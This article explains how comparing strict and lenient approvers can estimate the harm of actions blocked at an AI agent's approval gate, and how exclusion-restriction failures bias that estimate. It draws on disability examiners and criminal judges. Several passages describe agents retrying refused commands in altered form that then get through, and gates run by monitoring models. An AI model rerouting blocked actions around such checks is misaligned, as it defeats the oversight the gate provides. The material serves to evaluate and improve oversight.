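# Exclusion restriction failures when approvers do more than approve or block an AI agent's actions

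## How comparing strict and lenient approvers estimates the harm of blocked actions

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages and changing records. Some of those actions can do damage, so developers often add an approval gate. The agent submits each proposed action as a request, and an approver, who may be a person or another automated system, allows or blocks it. An approver's block rate is the share of requests they block, and strict approvers have higher block rates than lenient ones.

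Refusals take time and leave work undone, so people who run an approval process have reason to ask how much harm the blocked actions would have caused. They can't observe that harm because the actions never ran. Economists have long faced the same problem when studying decisions by judges, patent examiners and other officials. One method they use is the leniency design, also called a judge or examiner design, which estimates the effect of a decision by comparing similar cases assigned by chance to stricter and more lenient decision-makers.

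The comparison relies on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that which approver a request gets affects the outcome only through the block decision. But approvers of AI agents often also give reasons, edit commands, or watch some runs more closely than others, and these behaviors can affect the outcome too. When strict and lenient approvers differ in these behaviors, the estimate mixes their effects with the effect of blocking.

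### Why a blocked action has no outcome

Many requests never reach a human approver. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common three-stage gate in which deny rules stop dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk ones through, and a human decides the rest. An analyst can compare strict and lenient approvers only on the requests that humans decide, since a fixed rule treats a request the same way whoever is on duty.

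Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of old logs. If the approver agrees, the agent deletes the folder, and someone eventually finds out whether anything depended on it. If the approver refuses, the folder stays and nobody finds out. The record then contains the request and the refusal, but not whether the deletion would have caused harm.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), where the data contain outcomes only for cases that an earlier decision-maker let through. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would miss the court date only if the judge releases the defendant. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem while consulting for a small-loans company. He could check a model stricter than the loan officers, because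 the company had repayment records for the loans the model would have refused, but he could not check a more generous model, because the additional loans had never been made.

Estimating the harm of blocked requests from the harm rate of similar approved ones fails when approvers act on information that isn't in the log. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) treat this situation as the core of the problem. For example, an approver may block the deletion of a folder of old logs because they remember that it feeds a billing job, even though the recorded request looks just like a dozen harmless ones that were approved.

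Researchers who build their own test tasks can avoid all this because they know in advance which commands do damage. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested automated approvers for coding agents this way. When the approver saw the full dialogue and not just the command, the share of dangerous runs that ended in harm fell from 44.1% to 17.6%, while false blocks on the harmless counterpart tasks rose from 52.0% to 61.8%. A company with a live agent doesn't know in advance which commands do damage, but it may well have approvers who disagree, as a leniency design requires.

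### What the leniency design requires

In 1932 criminologists in New Jersey reported that the most severe judge in their data imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%, although defendants were assigned to judges at random. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) describes this finding and counts at least 136 studies that use similar disparities, on subjects from pre-trial detention to foster care and patents. As in a randomised trial, random assignment makes the judges' caseloads alike at the start, so any systematic difference in later outcomes must come from something the judges did.

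For a given request, let j be the approver, and let d = 1 if the approver blocks the request and d = 0 if the approver lets it run. Y(d, j) is the harm that follows if approver j makes decision d. Each request has one such potential outcome for every combination of decision and approver, but the log records only one of them. This notation assumes that the decision on one request doesn't affect the outcomes of other requests, which is doubtful if the agent remembers which requests were blocked.

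Chance assignment means that the choice of approver is unrelated to how risky a request is or how likely it is to be blocked. A random draw ensures this, and a rota may too, though perhaps only among requests of the same type that arrive in the same shift. The approvers must also have different block rates, because if two approvers block the same requests, there is no difference in outcomes to compare.

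Monotonicity is the assumption that the strict approver would block everything the lenient one blocks, and more. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2026) point out in *Leniency Designs* that this is a strong assumption, because it amounts to all decision-makers ranking the cases in the same order and differing only in the cutoff they use for blocking.

The exclusion restriction is the assumption that Y(d, j) = Y(d) for every request and every approver. Once the decision is fixed, the harm doesn't depend on which approver made it. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, calls this the most critical and typically the most controversial of the assumptions, and advises checking it separately for the cases on which the decision-makers would agree. For a gate, this means asking whether it matters which approver decides when both would let a request run, and whether it matters when both would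 refuse it.

How plausible the exclusion restriction is depends on the approver's job. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues find it reasonable for patent examiners unless the examiners also do things like advising the firms. Development Impact's *Judge leniency IV designs* notes that feedback from judges in business-plan contests may help an entrepreneur whatever the score, and suggests that the assumption is easiest to defend for people who mark anonymous essays and never meet the author. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, considered two officials screening applicants for a social programme. They thought the official's identity was "probably immaterial to the response" and worried about monotonicity instead. With AI agents, exclusion deserves at least as much concern as monotonicity, because a human approver who types a sentence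 of explanation gives the agent new text that could change its next action.

### A worked example

Approvers A and B each receive 1,000 randomly assigned requests. A blocks 10% of them and B blocks 30%. Monotonicity holds, so the requests fall into three groups. Both approvers would approve the always-approved requests, only B would block the marginal requests, and both would block the always-blocked requests.

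| Group, per 1,000 requests | Harmful if run | Harms under A (lenient) | Harms under B (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 always approved | 2% | 14 | 14 |
| 200 marginal | 15% | 30 | 0 |
| 100 always blocked | not observed | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | | 44 | 14 |

The analyst cannot see the groups. What the analyst has is 44 harms under A, 14 under B, 100 blocks by A and 300 by B. The leniency estimate divides the difference in harm by the difference in blocks:

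estimate = (harm rate under A − harm rate under B) / (block rate of B − block rate of A) = (0.044 − 0.014) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.15

That is the correct answer for the marginal requests, those that only B refused, 15% of which would have done harm. An estimate based on approved requests would have been far too low. Approver A allowed 900 requests and 44 of them did harm, or 4.9%, less than a third of the true rate for the marginal requests.

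The divisor, 0.20, is the difference between the two approvers' block rates. It is also the share of requests that are marginal, because the approvers decide differently only on those. The always-approved requests add 14 harms to both totals, so those harms cancel when one total is subtracted from the other.

Requests that every approver blocks also don't affect the estimate, which limits what the method can show. The estimate would be 0.15 whether 60% of those requests would have been disastrous or none would have been. Imbens defends such partial answers as what a second-best setting allows. The gap is a problem for a gate because the requests that every approver blocks probably include the most dangerous ones. The estimate can help decide whether to make a gate somewhat stricter or looser, but it is little help in deciding whether to remove the gate.

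The example also ignores sampling error. With 1,000 requests per approver, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.04, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.23. A hundred times as many requests would cut the standard error to a tenth of that size.

With more than two approvers, the analyst in effect repeats the comparison for every pair and averages the results. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that each pair's weight is proportional to the square of the difference between its block rates, so pairs with very different rates dominate the average. They also explain why the analyst should leave out a request when computing the block rate of the approver who handled it. The decision on that request reflects how risky it looked. When each approver has few requests, including that decision makes the measure of strictness depend noticeably on the request's own risk,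 which brings back the bias the design was meant to remove.

### How a second channel changes the estimate

Now suppose that whenever B approves a request, B also sends a short warning to the engineer who owns the system, and these warnings prevent 4 of the 14 harms among the always-approved requests. B's total falls from 14 to 10, so the difference between the approvers rises to 34 and the estimate becomes 34/200 = 0.17. The marginal requests are as dangerous as before, and the extra 0.02 comes from warnings about requests that nobody blocked.

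The general formula takes a few lines. Let Y(d) be the harm after decision d when no second channel is at work, and let S(j) be the harm per request that approver j prevents by second channels. Write D(A) and D(B) for the decisions that the two approvers would make on a request. Then

harm rate under j = average of Y(D(j)) − S(j)

Subtracting B's harm rate from A's gives

harm rate under A − harm rate under B = average of [Y(D(A)) − Y(D(B))] + S(B) − S(A)

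The bracket is zero wherever A and B decide alike. It differs from zero only for marginal requests, where it equals Y(0) − Y(1), the harm if the action runs minus the harm if it does not. Marginal requests make up a share of all requests equal to the gap. Dividing by the gap therefore leaves

estimate = true value + [S(B) − S(A)] / (gap in block rates)

The error is how much more harm per request the strict approver prevents through second channels than the lenient approver does, divided by the gap in their block rates. For B's warnings, this is 0.004/0.20 = 0.02.

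The direction of the bias depends on which approver does more beyond approving or blocking. Blocked actions look more dangerous than they are if the strict approver does more, and less dangerous if the lenient approver compensates by watching closely. The second error can be large. If A caught 30 of the 44 harms by stepping in after approval, both approvers would end with 14 and the estimate would be zero. An analyst who trusted the exclusion restriction would then conclude that B's extra refusals had prevented no harm, when 15% of them had stopped a harmful action. S(j) can also be negative, for instance if an approver's vague instructions lead the agent to do damage it would not otherwise have done.

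The method divides the difference in harm between strict and lenient approvers by the gap in their block rates. If approvers also affect harm in ways other than blocking, a small gap magnifies even a small effect of this kind. The table shows how the estimate changes when the strict approver prevents one extra harm per 1,000 requests in these other ways.

| Gap in block rates | Error in the estimate |
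|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 0.005 |
| 10 percentage points | 0.01 |
| 5 percentage points | 0.02 |
| 2 percentage points | 0.05 |

If the gap is 2 percentage points, only 20 requests per 1,000 are marginal, and a 15% harm rate among them means 3 harms. One additional harm would raise the estimate from 15% to 20%. Narrow gaps are common. Development Impact puts the typical difference that a decision-maker's leniency makes to the chance of treatment at 5 to 10 percentage points. More data reduces the random error in the estimate but not the error from second channels, so a very large log can produce a precise but wrong result.

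Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996) derived the formula for instrumental variables in general, and Goldsmith-Pinkham (2023) sets out their result in *Canonical Research Designs IV*. An instrumental variable, such as a lottery, shifts who gets a treatment and, if exclusion holds, affects the outcome in no other way. In a leniency design, the instrument is the assignment to an approver. The formula's error term is the average direct effect of the assignment on the cases whose treatment it does not change, multiplied by the ratio of those cases to the cases whose treatment it does change. At the gate, 800 requests in every 1,000 get the same decision from A and B, and 200 do not. B's warnings prevent 4 harms among the 800, or 0.005 per request, so the error term is 0.005 × 800/200, which is again 0.02.

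In that version, the main term includes any second-channel effect on the marginal requests, so it covers everything that changes for a marginal request when it goes to the strict approver. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin also give a simpler form for direct effects that are the same with and without treatment. The direct effect on marginal requests can then move into the error as well, which gives the formula above. Defining Y(d) as the harm with no second channel gives the same formula without that condition.

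A medical example that Imbens discusses illustrates how large the bias from an exclusion restriction failure could be. Researchers sent randomly chosen physicians a letter reminding them to vaccinate patients against influenza. The letters raised vaccination by 11.9 percentage points and lowered flu-related hospital visits by 1.5 points, which implies 0.125 fewer visits per vaccination, though with a standard error of 0.09. Imbens notes that the letter might also have led physicians to tell high-risk patients to avoid exposure, including patients who would have been vaccinated anyway. If such advice had prevented one visit per 200 patients, it would account for 0.005/0.119, or about 0.04, of the estimated 0.125, which is about a third of the vaccine's apparent benefit.

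With many approvers, the error is the slope from regressing S(j), the effect of approver j through second channels, on block rates. The error is zero if S(j) and block rates are uncorrelated, an assumption known as average exclusion, which is weaker than the exclusion restriction. An analyst who can bound the difference in S between approvers can also bound the error.

### Harm of the blocked action and effect of blocking

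The true value in the formula is the average of Y(0) − Y(1) among marginal requests, where Y(0) is the harm if the action runs and Y(1) is the harm after a refusal. In the worked example, Y(1) was zero, so the estimate equalled the harm of the blocked action, meaning the harm it would have done if it had run as proposed.

Lending fits that pattern. In D'Amour's account, nobody can default on a loan they never received, so the outcome after a denial has a known value and drops out of the analysis. An agent, however, carries on after a refusal. It may give up on the step, ask its user, or reach the same end with another command. The effect of blocking is the change in total harm caused by refusing a request, including any harm from what the agent does next.

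Suppose that B refuses 30 harmful marginal requests, and the agent retries 10 of them in a different form that gets through and does the same damage. B's total rises from 14 to 24, and the estimate falls to 20/200 = 0.10. Requests that both approvers block may also come back, but they add the same harm to both totals and cancel out. The estimate of 0.10 is correct for the effect of blocking, but it understates the harm of the blocked action, which is still 0.15. The exclusion restriction still holds if a refusal from A would have led to the same retries as a refusal from B. If B's refusals steer the agent differently from A's, the retries become a second channel through which the choice of approver affects harm.

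Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, measured how far apart such quantities can be. Their agent worked in a bash sandbox, a sealed-off command-line environment, and harm meant breaking one of the sandbox's rules. Of 7,200 recorded runs without a gate, 34.45% ended in harm. They then considered two gates, the second stricter than the first. Each gate refuses a command when a monitoring model scores it as too risky, and lets the agent try something else.

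| How the refusals count | Harm, gate 1 | Harm, gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Drop the refused commands, keep the rest of the run as recorded | 31.1% | 19.0% |
| Treat the first refusal as the end of the run | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Live runs, with retries | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Treating refusals as final overstated the gates' performance by 4.3 and 6.5 percentage points, because agents that carried on sometimes did harm later. But harm in live runs was also lower than the estimate from deleting the refused commands, probably because a refusal changes the rest of the run and prevents some of the damage in the original recording. Blocking a command can therefore prevent more or less harm than the command itself would have caused.

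What a leniency design estimates depends on which harm the analyst counts as the outcome. If the analyst counts all harm in the rest of the run, the design estimates the effect of blocking, which is the number to use when deciding how strict a gate should be. Counting only the harm done by the reviewed action itself brings the estimate closer to the harm the blocked action would have done, which is a better guide to how dangerous the agent's proposals are.

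### Two problems that resemble an exclusion failure

Even if approvers only approve or block, the estimate can be wrong when they are assigned different kinds of requests. Suppose B works nights, when agents carry out riskier maintenance, and 4% of B's always-approved requests are harmful, compared with 2% of A's. B then ends with 28 harms, and the estimate is (44 − 28)/200 = 0.08. Development Impact describes a real case in which bail hearings after drunk-driving arrests cluster in evenings and at weekends. Judges who work those shifts see a different mix of defendants, so researchers have to compare judges within the same shift. An analyst can look for the problem by checking whether A's and B's requests differed before anyone reviewed them.

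Random assignment makes the requests that strict and lenient approvers receive comparable on average, but it doesn't ensure that the exclusion restriction holds. Goldsmith-Pinkham illustrates this with the Vietnam draft lottery, which economists have used to study the effects of military service. The draw was random, but some men whose numbers made them likely to be drafted stayed in school or left for Canada, and those choices could affect their later lives whether or not they served. Similarly, a company could assign requests to approvers at random and still have one approver who writes helpful comments and another who writes none.

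Approvers' private knowledge invalidates the comparison of approved with blocked requests, as in the billing job example. The leniency design can tolerate this knowledge because it compares all requests that went to A with all requests that went to B, whatever the reasons for each decision. The design has a problem when approvers rank requests differently because they know different things or differ in skill. Chyn and colleagues treat this as a threat to monotonicity.

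With the same block rates of 10% and 30%, suppose that B blocks 250 requests that A would approve, 16% of them harmful, while A blocks 50 that B would approve, 40% of them harmful. A lets through 40 harmful requests that B blocks, and B lets through 20 that A blocks. The estimate is (40 − 20)/200 = 0.10, lower than the harm rate in either group of disputed requests. This happens without a second channel, because the approvers disagree about which requests are dangerous. Such disagreement violates monotonicity, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite work on panels of judges, where several judges rule on the same case, that found frequent violations and little resulting bias. They also cite a study of radiologists in which skill explained about 40% of the variation in leniency, so the finding about judges may not apply to every kind of approver.

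An approver's private knowledge leads to a violation of the exclusion restriction only when the approver uses it for something besides deciding whether to approve or block. An approver who knows about the billing job can block the deletion without violating the restriction. Telling the agent about the job as well would violate it, because that changes what the agent will do next.

### Work on agent logs so far

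As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a leniency design applied to the logs of an AI agent's approval gate. Research on those logs has handled the missing outcome in other ways. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) replays 1,209 harmless recorded runs and 949 runs containing attacks, and counts how often different gate rules would have paused a run for approval. The replay keeps counting later calls even though a real refusal might have changed the rest of the run, so the paper draws no conclusions about harm prevented.

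Zhao and colleagues use a more direct method than comparing approvers, and it needs no exclusion restriction. They save the state of the sandbox before each risky command, then rerun the agent from that point with the command refused. Their reruns predicted harm rates of 27.9% and 15.8% for the two gates, against 28.8% and 16.5% in live runs. The method works only where the state can be saved and restored, which rules out cases such as a live customer database or a message already sent. In those cases, comparing approvers may be the only source of evidence that does not require deliberately letting dangerous actions run. The evidence on how second channels distort such comparisons comes from human officials, including the examiners who decide disability benefit claims.

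## Disability examiners: when waiting time was mistaken for the effect of the decision

Social Security Disability Insurance pays a monthly benefit to Americans whose health prevents them from working. Some recipients could probably still hold a job, and economists want to know how many would be employed without the benefit. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) estimated this with a leniency design. In later work with David Autor, the three economists measured a second channel that had biased the estimate.

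An examiner in a state office makes the first decision on each application. An examiner who denies many applications is like a strict approver, and the outcome is the applicant's later employment instead of harm.

### The estimate from allowance rates

Maestas and colleagues studied 2.2 million applications that about 8,700 examiners decided in 2005 and 2006. Managers at twelve offices told them that a computer program gave nearly every new case to the next available examiner. The main exceptions were terminal illnesses and, in some offices, certain types of condition that went to trainees. The researchers so compared examiners within the same office and adjusted for terminal illness and type of condition. They measured leniency by the examiner's allowance rate, the share of applications the examiner approved, excluding the applicant's own.

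Examiners' allowance rates ranged from almost zero to 100%. For people who applied in 2005, going from the lowest rate to the highest raised the chance of eventually receiving benefits by only 20.4 percentage points, because many applicants who lose at first win on appeal. The same change lowered the chance of being employed two years later, defined as earning at least $1,000 in the year, by 5.7 points. Dividing 5.7 by 0.204 gives an apparent 28-point reduction in employment from an award, among applicants whose eventual award depended on which examiner they got.

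That division attributes the whole difference in employment to awards. The researchers acknowledged this weakness, citing a 1991 warning by the economist Donald Parsons that applying for benefits may itself make people less employable.

### How appeals lengthened the wait

An applicant who earns more than about $1,000 a month while a claim is open risks losing it, because the earnings show an ability to work. Most applicants therefore work little or not at all until they have a final answer. Applicants whom the examiner allows get that answer quickly, but those denied can ask for reconsideration, then go to an administrative law judge, an appeals council and finally a federal court. Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2015) found in *Does Delay Cause Decay?* that 64% of denied applicants continued their claims. Total waiting time averaged 3.6 months for applicants allowed at the first decision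 and 19.3 months for those denied.

A long spell out of work can make it harder to find a job afterwards, because skills may fade and employers may distrust a gap in someone's record. A strict examiner leaves more applicants without benefits, which pushes some of them back to work, but also causes more of them to spend a year or two in appeals, which makes them less likely to work later. The second effect offsets part of the first, so a design that accounts only for awards understates how much an award reduces employment.

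Maestas and colleagues tried a rough correction. They took the difference in waiting time between the strictest and most lenient examiners to be four months, and used an estimate from an early draft of the delay study that each month of waiting reduced employment by 0.4 percentage points. Adding back those 1.6 points raised the estimated effect of an award from 28 to about 35 points.

### Using examiner speed to separate the two effects

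A stricter examiner changes both awards and waiting times, so allowance rates alone can't separate their effects. Autor and colleagues therefore used differences in how fast examiners work, which changed waiting times but not awards. Within a single office, and after adjustment for the mix of cases, examiners' average processing times had a standard deviation of 0.4 months.

An applicant whose examiner was on average a month slower waited 0.53 months longer in total. That applicant was no more or less likely to receive benefits, but was 0.23 percentage points less likely to be employed three years later. Dividing 0.23 by 0.53 gives about 0.44 percentage points of employment lost per month of waiting. Estimating the effects of waiting and of the award together gives 0.47.

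The rest is arithmetic. Going from the strictest to the most lenient examiner changes employment by

(effect of an award × change in awards) + (effect of a month's wait × change in months waited)

In the 2015 data, that move lowered employment at three years by 4.65 points, raised the chance of an award by 16.5 points, and shortened the total wait by 7.0 months. Therefore

−4.65 = (effect of an award × 0.165) + (−0.47 × −7.0)

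The last product is +3.3 points, the employment that applicants of lenient examiners keep because they wait less. The awards must then account for −7.95 points, which gives −7.95/0.165, or −48. Leaving out the waiting term gives −4.65/0.165, or −28, close to the published single-channel estimate of −27.

The formula for the error is the same as at an approval gate. Waiting made a difference of only 3.3 percentage points between the most extreme examiners. Dividing that by 0.165 gives an error of 20 points, almost as large as the original estimate.

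### Why speed was harmless and appeals were not

Examiners' own speed was also a second channel, but it barely affected the estimate because speed and allowance rate were almost uncorrelated (0.016). Strict and lenient examiners therefore had similar mixtures of fast and slow work, and the effects of speed cancelled out, as average exclusion requires.

Appeals were different because they follow from denials. An examiner who denies more people sends more people into appeals, however quickly the examiner works. In 2013, Maestas and colleagues had plotted waiting times against examiners' leniency. The time to a first decision was about four months at every level of leniency, but the time to a final decision was shorter for applicants with more lenient examiners. Anyone with records of waiting times can draw the same plot, which gives a better warning of the problem than the standard statistical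 test.

That test, known as an overidentification test, checks whether applicants' employment rates differ between examiners with the same allowance rate. If they do, something besides the allowance rate must affect employment. Autor, Maestas and colleagues ran it in the 2017 revision of *Does Delay Cause Decay?*, with the allowance rate as the only channel, and got a p-value of 0.25 at three years, which is no evidence of a second channel. In the 2015 version the p-value was 0.053, just short of rejection at the 5% level. The test has little power here because examiners with the same allowance rate also send about the same share of applicants into appeals. A second channel that closely follows the allowance rate causes the most bias and is the hardest for this test to detect.

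### How solid the correction is

The table gives the estimated reduction in employment caused by an award, in percentage points, from both versions of the study.

| Version and time since first decision | Ignoring waiting | Accounting for waiting | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, three years | 27.3 | 47.8 | 20.5 (6.4) |
| 2015, six years | 16.6 | 25.4 | 8.8 (6.2) |
| 2017, three years | 31.8 | 45.6 | 13.9 (5.8) |
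| 2017, six years | 21.4 | 26.5 | 5.1 (5.0) |

Both versions find a statistically significant error at three years but not at six, by which time the measured effect of waiting on employment had faded. The three-year error is about a third smaller in the revision. Among other changes, the revision kept applicants who later died, because the agency learns of deaths more reliably when the person was receiving benefits. Earlier waiting can't affect the employment of someone who has died, which helps explain why the estimated reduction in employment from a month's wait fell from 0.47 to 0.31 points. The direction of the error looks secure, but its size depends a good deal on such choices.

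The programme's rules made it possible to check whether waiting was the cause. Benefits can't start until five months after the disability begins, and applicants have to stay out of substantial work during that time anyway. Delay by a slow examiner should therefore reduce later employment only if it falls after those five months. Among applicants allowed at the first decision, the revision found that a month of delay inside the period had a small and insignificant effect on employment three years later (−0.07 points), while a month after it reduced employment by 0.46 points.

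The correction also assumes that each month of waiting has about the same effect, whether it comes early or late in the process. Examiner speed shifts waiting times by weeks, whereas appeals can add years. Autor and colleagues found some support for this assumption in the short run. Three years out, each extra month of waiting had lowered employment by 0.52 percentage points among applicants allowed at the initial decision, and by 0.44 among all who were eventually allowed, whose average wait was four times as long. At six years the estimates were further apart, at 0.38 and 0.21.

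Autor and colleagues call other assumptions "fundamentally untestable". A denial from a strict examiner must not make an applicant more likely to appeal than a denial from a lenient one would, and judges hearing appeals must not consider the first examiner's reputation.

Waiting time also distorted comparisons between groups. In the revision, the three-year estimate that ignored waiting time was 34.6 points for applicants who had earned less than the median before their disability and 28.6 points for those who had earned more. Correcting for waiting time reversed the order, to 41.8 and 50.6 points, because waiting did more harm to the higher earners. An analyst comparing blocked file deletions with blocked messages could make the same mistake if waiting matters more for one than for the other.

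### First decision or final award

Whether appeals count as a second channel depends on how the analyst defines the treatment. Maestas and colleagues defined it as the final award, meaning whether the applicant ever received benefits within the period they could observe. Under that definition, the first examiner affects employment through both the award and the time spent waiting for it, and the waiting violates the exclusion restriction.

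If the treatment is instead the first decision, the appeal that a denial causes and the resulting wait are both part of the denial's effect. No correction is needed as long as denials from strict and lenient examiners lead to the same appeals. Maestas and colleagues estimated that the first decision depended on the examiner in 60% of cases. Dividing the same 5.7-point difference in employment by 0.60 gives an effect of roughly 10 points for a first allowance, compared with 28 for a final award. The effect of a first allowance is smaller mainly because many people denied at first receive benefits later.

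The 10-point figure would help an agency predict what happens if examiners become more lenient. But the researchers wanted to know how many recipients could work, and the figure is little help in estimating that. They needed the effect of the award with waiting time held constant, so they had to account for the second channel.

### Waiting at an approval gate

The same choice arises when users can take a refusal to someone else. In the earlier example, approver A blocks 100 of 1,000 requests and approver B blocks 300, and 15% of the 200 marginal requests are harmful. Suppose users take refusals to a senior engineer, who overrules half of B's 200 extra refusals some hours later, harmful and harmless alike. Requests that both approvers refuse still don't affect the difference between them. That difference is 200 requests if the treatment is the first refusal, and 100 if the treatment is the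 action never running.

The system may change before a delayed action runs. A command that was safe in the morning may overwrite work a colleague did in the afternoon, or somebody may notice a mistake during the delay and withdraw the request.

| Effect of the delay | Harms under A | Harms under B | Estimate per first refusal | Estimate per action that never ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 29 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
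| 5 more harms | 44 | 34 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 fewer harms | 44 | 24 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In every row, the estimate per first refusal correctly measures the effect of blocking, which includes the delay a refusal causes. The estimate per action that never ran should be 0.15, the harm of the blocked action, but it is correct only when the delay makes no difference. Computing this second estimate requires a log that links each refusal to the later decision on the same action. Social Security keeps such records across its stages of appeal, but a gate that treats a resubmitted command as a new request does not.

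The parallel with disability claims has limits. Applicants lose skills and contacts while they wait, so delay reduced their employment. A language model doesn't become less capable by sitting idle, so any effect of delay comes from changes in the system or in what its users do meanwhile. Those changes can raise or lower the outcome, so the direction of the bias isn't known in advance. The effect may also be negligible where an automated reviewer answers in seconds. Disability applicants have little choice but to wait, whereas an agent may go on with other work or try another route to the same end.

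Approvers' response times are also less useful than examiners' speed for measuring the effect of delay. Gate logs can easily record when a request arrived and when somebody answered it, so an analyst could compute each approver's average speed and repeat the calculation above. Autor and colleagues could argue that an examiner affects an applicant only through the first decision and the time it takes, because a fixed formula sets the benefit amount. An approver who takes ten minutes over a command, however, may spend that time checking the agent's earlier actions or writing it a comment. A comparison of slow and fast approvers would then count the effects of the checking and the comment as effects of the delay.

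## Criminal court judges who make several decisions at once

Criminal court judges make several decisions about the same person, unlike disability examiners, who make one. At a bail hearing, a judge may detain the defendant until trial, release them under supervision or release them freely, and in some courts the same judge decides whether to appoint a public defender. A trial judge may dismiss the charges, convict, imprison, fine or order probation. An approver who can comment on a command as well as block it is in a similar position, so the methods economists developed for judges are the obvious ones to try for approvers.

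### Comparing judges on detention alone

Suppose a court assigns bail hearings to three judges at random, and a researcher wants to know how detention affects the chance of conviction. For every defendant, detention raises that chance by 20 percentage points and a public defender lowers it by 10.

| Judge | Detained | Public defender | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 56% |
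| C | 50% | 50% | 54% |

A researcher who compares judges A and B on detention alone divides the 6-point difference in conviction rates by the 20-point difference in detention rates and gets an effect of 0.30, when the true effect is 0.20. Per 100 defendants, B detains 20 more people, which adds 4 convictions. B also leaves 20 more people without a public defender, which adds 2 convictions that the researcher wrongly attributes to detention. If B had instead appointed defenders for 70% of defendants, B's conviction rate would have been 52% and the estimate 0.10, which is too low.

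Chyn and colleagues point out that two yes-or-no decisions sort defendants into four groups, which a study of detention alone merges into two. Some combinations of decisions are hard to separate. For example, *The Role of Mandated Mental Health Treatment in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) estimates the effect of court-ordered mental health treatment, but the judges who order it can also order treatment for drug or alcohol problems, so the paper has to model both orders.

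### Average exclusion and how to check it

The estimate is still correct under average exclusion, which here means that the effects of appointing defenders are unrelated to judges' detention rates. In that case, appointing defenders doesn't bias the comparison between strict and lenient judges.

When the court records the other decision, a researcher can look for the tilt directly. Let p(j) be the share of defendants that judge j detains and q(j) the share for whom judge j appoints a defender. If a defender has the same effect on everyone, then

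error in the estimate = (effect of a defender) × (slope of q on p across judges)

Between A and B, the appointment rate falls by 20 points as the detention rate rises by 20 points. The slope is therefore −1, and the error is −0.10 × −1 = +0.10, as before. The slope is more useful than a significance test of the correlation between the two rates because it shows how large the error could be. A slope of 0.1 would limit the error to a tenth of a defender's effect.

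The number of judges limits this check, however many cases each hears. With 20 judges, the correlation between two unrelated rates has a standard error of about 0.23, so a real correlation of 0.3 could easily go unnoticed. Average exclusion can also fail when the rates are uncorrelated. For example, strict and lenient judges might appoint defenders equally often, but the strict ones might reserve them for defendants who benefit more.

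Average exclusion is harder to defend when the decisions are alternatives to one another. Humphries, Ouss and colleagues (2025), in *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism*, note that a judge's rates of dismissal, conviction without prison and imprisonment must add up to 100%. A judge who imprisons more people has to dismiss fewer cases or convict fewer people without prison, so the rates are likely to be correlated. By contrast, a judge can grant or deny a public defender regardless of the detention decision, so those two rates could be uncorrelated.

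### Estimating several effects together

If strict judges appoint fewer defenders, the researcher can try to estimate the effects of detention and defenders together. Judge C makes this possible in the example. A and C appoint defenders equally often, so the 4-point difference between their conviction rates must come from detention, and 4/20 gives the correct effect of 0.20. B and C detain equally often, so the 2-point difference between their conviction rates must come from defenders, and 2/20 gives the correct reduction of 0.10. With many judges, a regression finds the pair of effects that best fits all their outcomes. Economists call this two-stage least squares with multiple treatments. Autor and colleagues used it to separate the effects of disability awards from those of waiting time.

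The calculation works because every defendant in the example responds the same way. When defendants respond differently, two judges with the same detention rate may be detaining different people, and the estimated effect of another of their decisions then includes the resulting difference in outcomes.

Humphries and colleagues derived a formula for this error. Take two trial judges who imprison the same share of defendants, while the second convicts 10 more per 100 without sending them to prison. The researcher hopes that the first judge would have dismissed all 10 of those cases. But the judges might differ like this:

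| Outcome under the first judge | Outcome under the second judge | Defendants per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | Convicted, no prison | 6 |
| Prison | Convicted, no prison | 4 |
| Dismissed | Prison | 4 |

Four people avoid prison under the second judge and four others go there, so the imprisonment rates match. The estimated effect of conviction then contains an error of

(4/10) × (effect of prison on the four who go there only under the second judge − effect of prison on the four who avoid it)

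where the effect of prison is relative to conviction without prison. If prison lowers reoffending by 20 points among those who go there only under the second judge and by 5 points among those who avoid it, the error is 0.4 × (−0.20 + 0.05) = −0.06. Conviction would look 6 points less harmful than it is. If prison affects both sets of people equally, the error disappears, so the method doesn't need every effect to be the same for everyone. It does need the people whom the judges swap to be alike in this respect.

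The alternative is to assume that judges disagree only in limited ways. If all judges rank cases on a single scale of seriousness and differ only in their cutoffs for conviction and for prison, two judges with the same imprisonment rate imprison the same people, and no swaps occur. This is a strong assumption if judges consider the evidence when deciding guilt and the defendant's history when deciding the sentence. Humphries and colleagues show that if judges decide in those two steps, the method can still estimate the effect of prison relative to conviction, but not the effect of conviction relative to dismissal. If judges weigh everything together, as plea bargaining encourages, neither estimate is reliable without further assumptions.

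Bhuller and Sigstad (2022), in *2SLS with Multiple Treatments*, worked out exactly which conditions the regression needs when effects vary freely. Applied to judges, the first of their two conditions is that, among judges with the same conviction rate, those who imprison more often must not on average be less likely to imprison any particular defendant. This is probably true of most defendants. The second condition, "no cross effects", is much harder to meet. For every type of defendant, the judges who would convict must have the same average imprisonment rate as the judges who would acquit, after a linear adjustment for conviction rates. In an example with nine judges, the condition fails when one judge switches from acquitting to convicting one type of defendant. Bhuller and Sigstad call it a knife-edge condition, although they add that small violations cause little bias when effects don't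 vary much.

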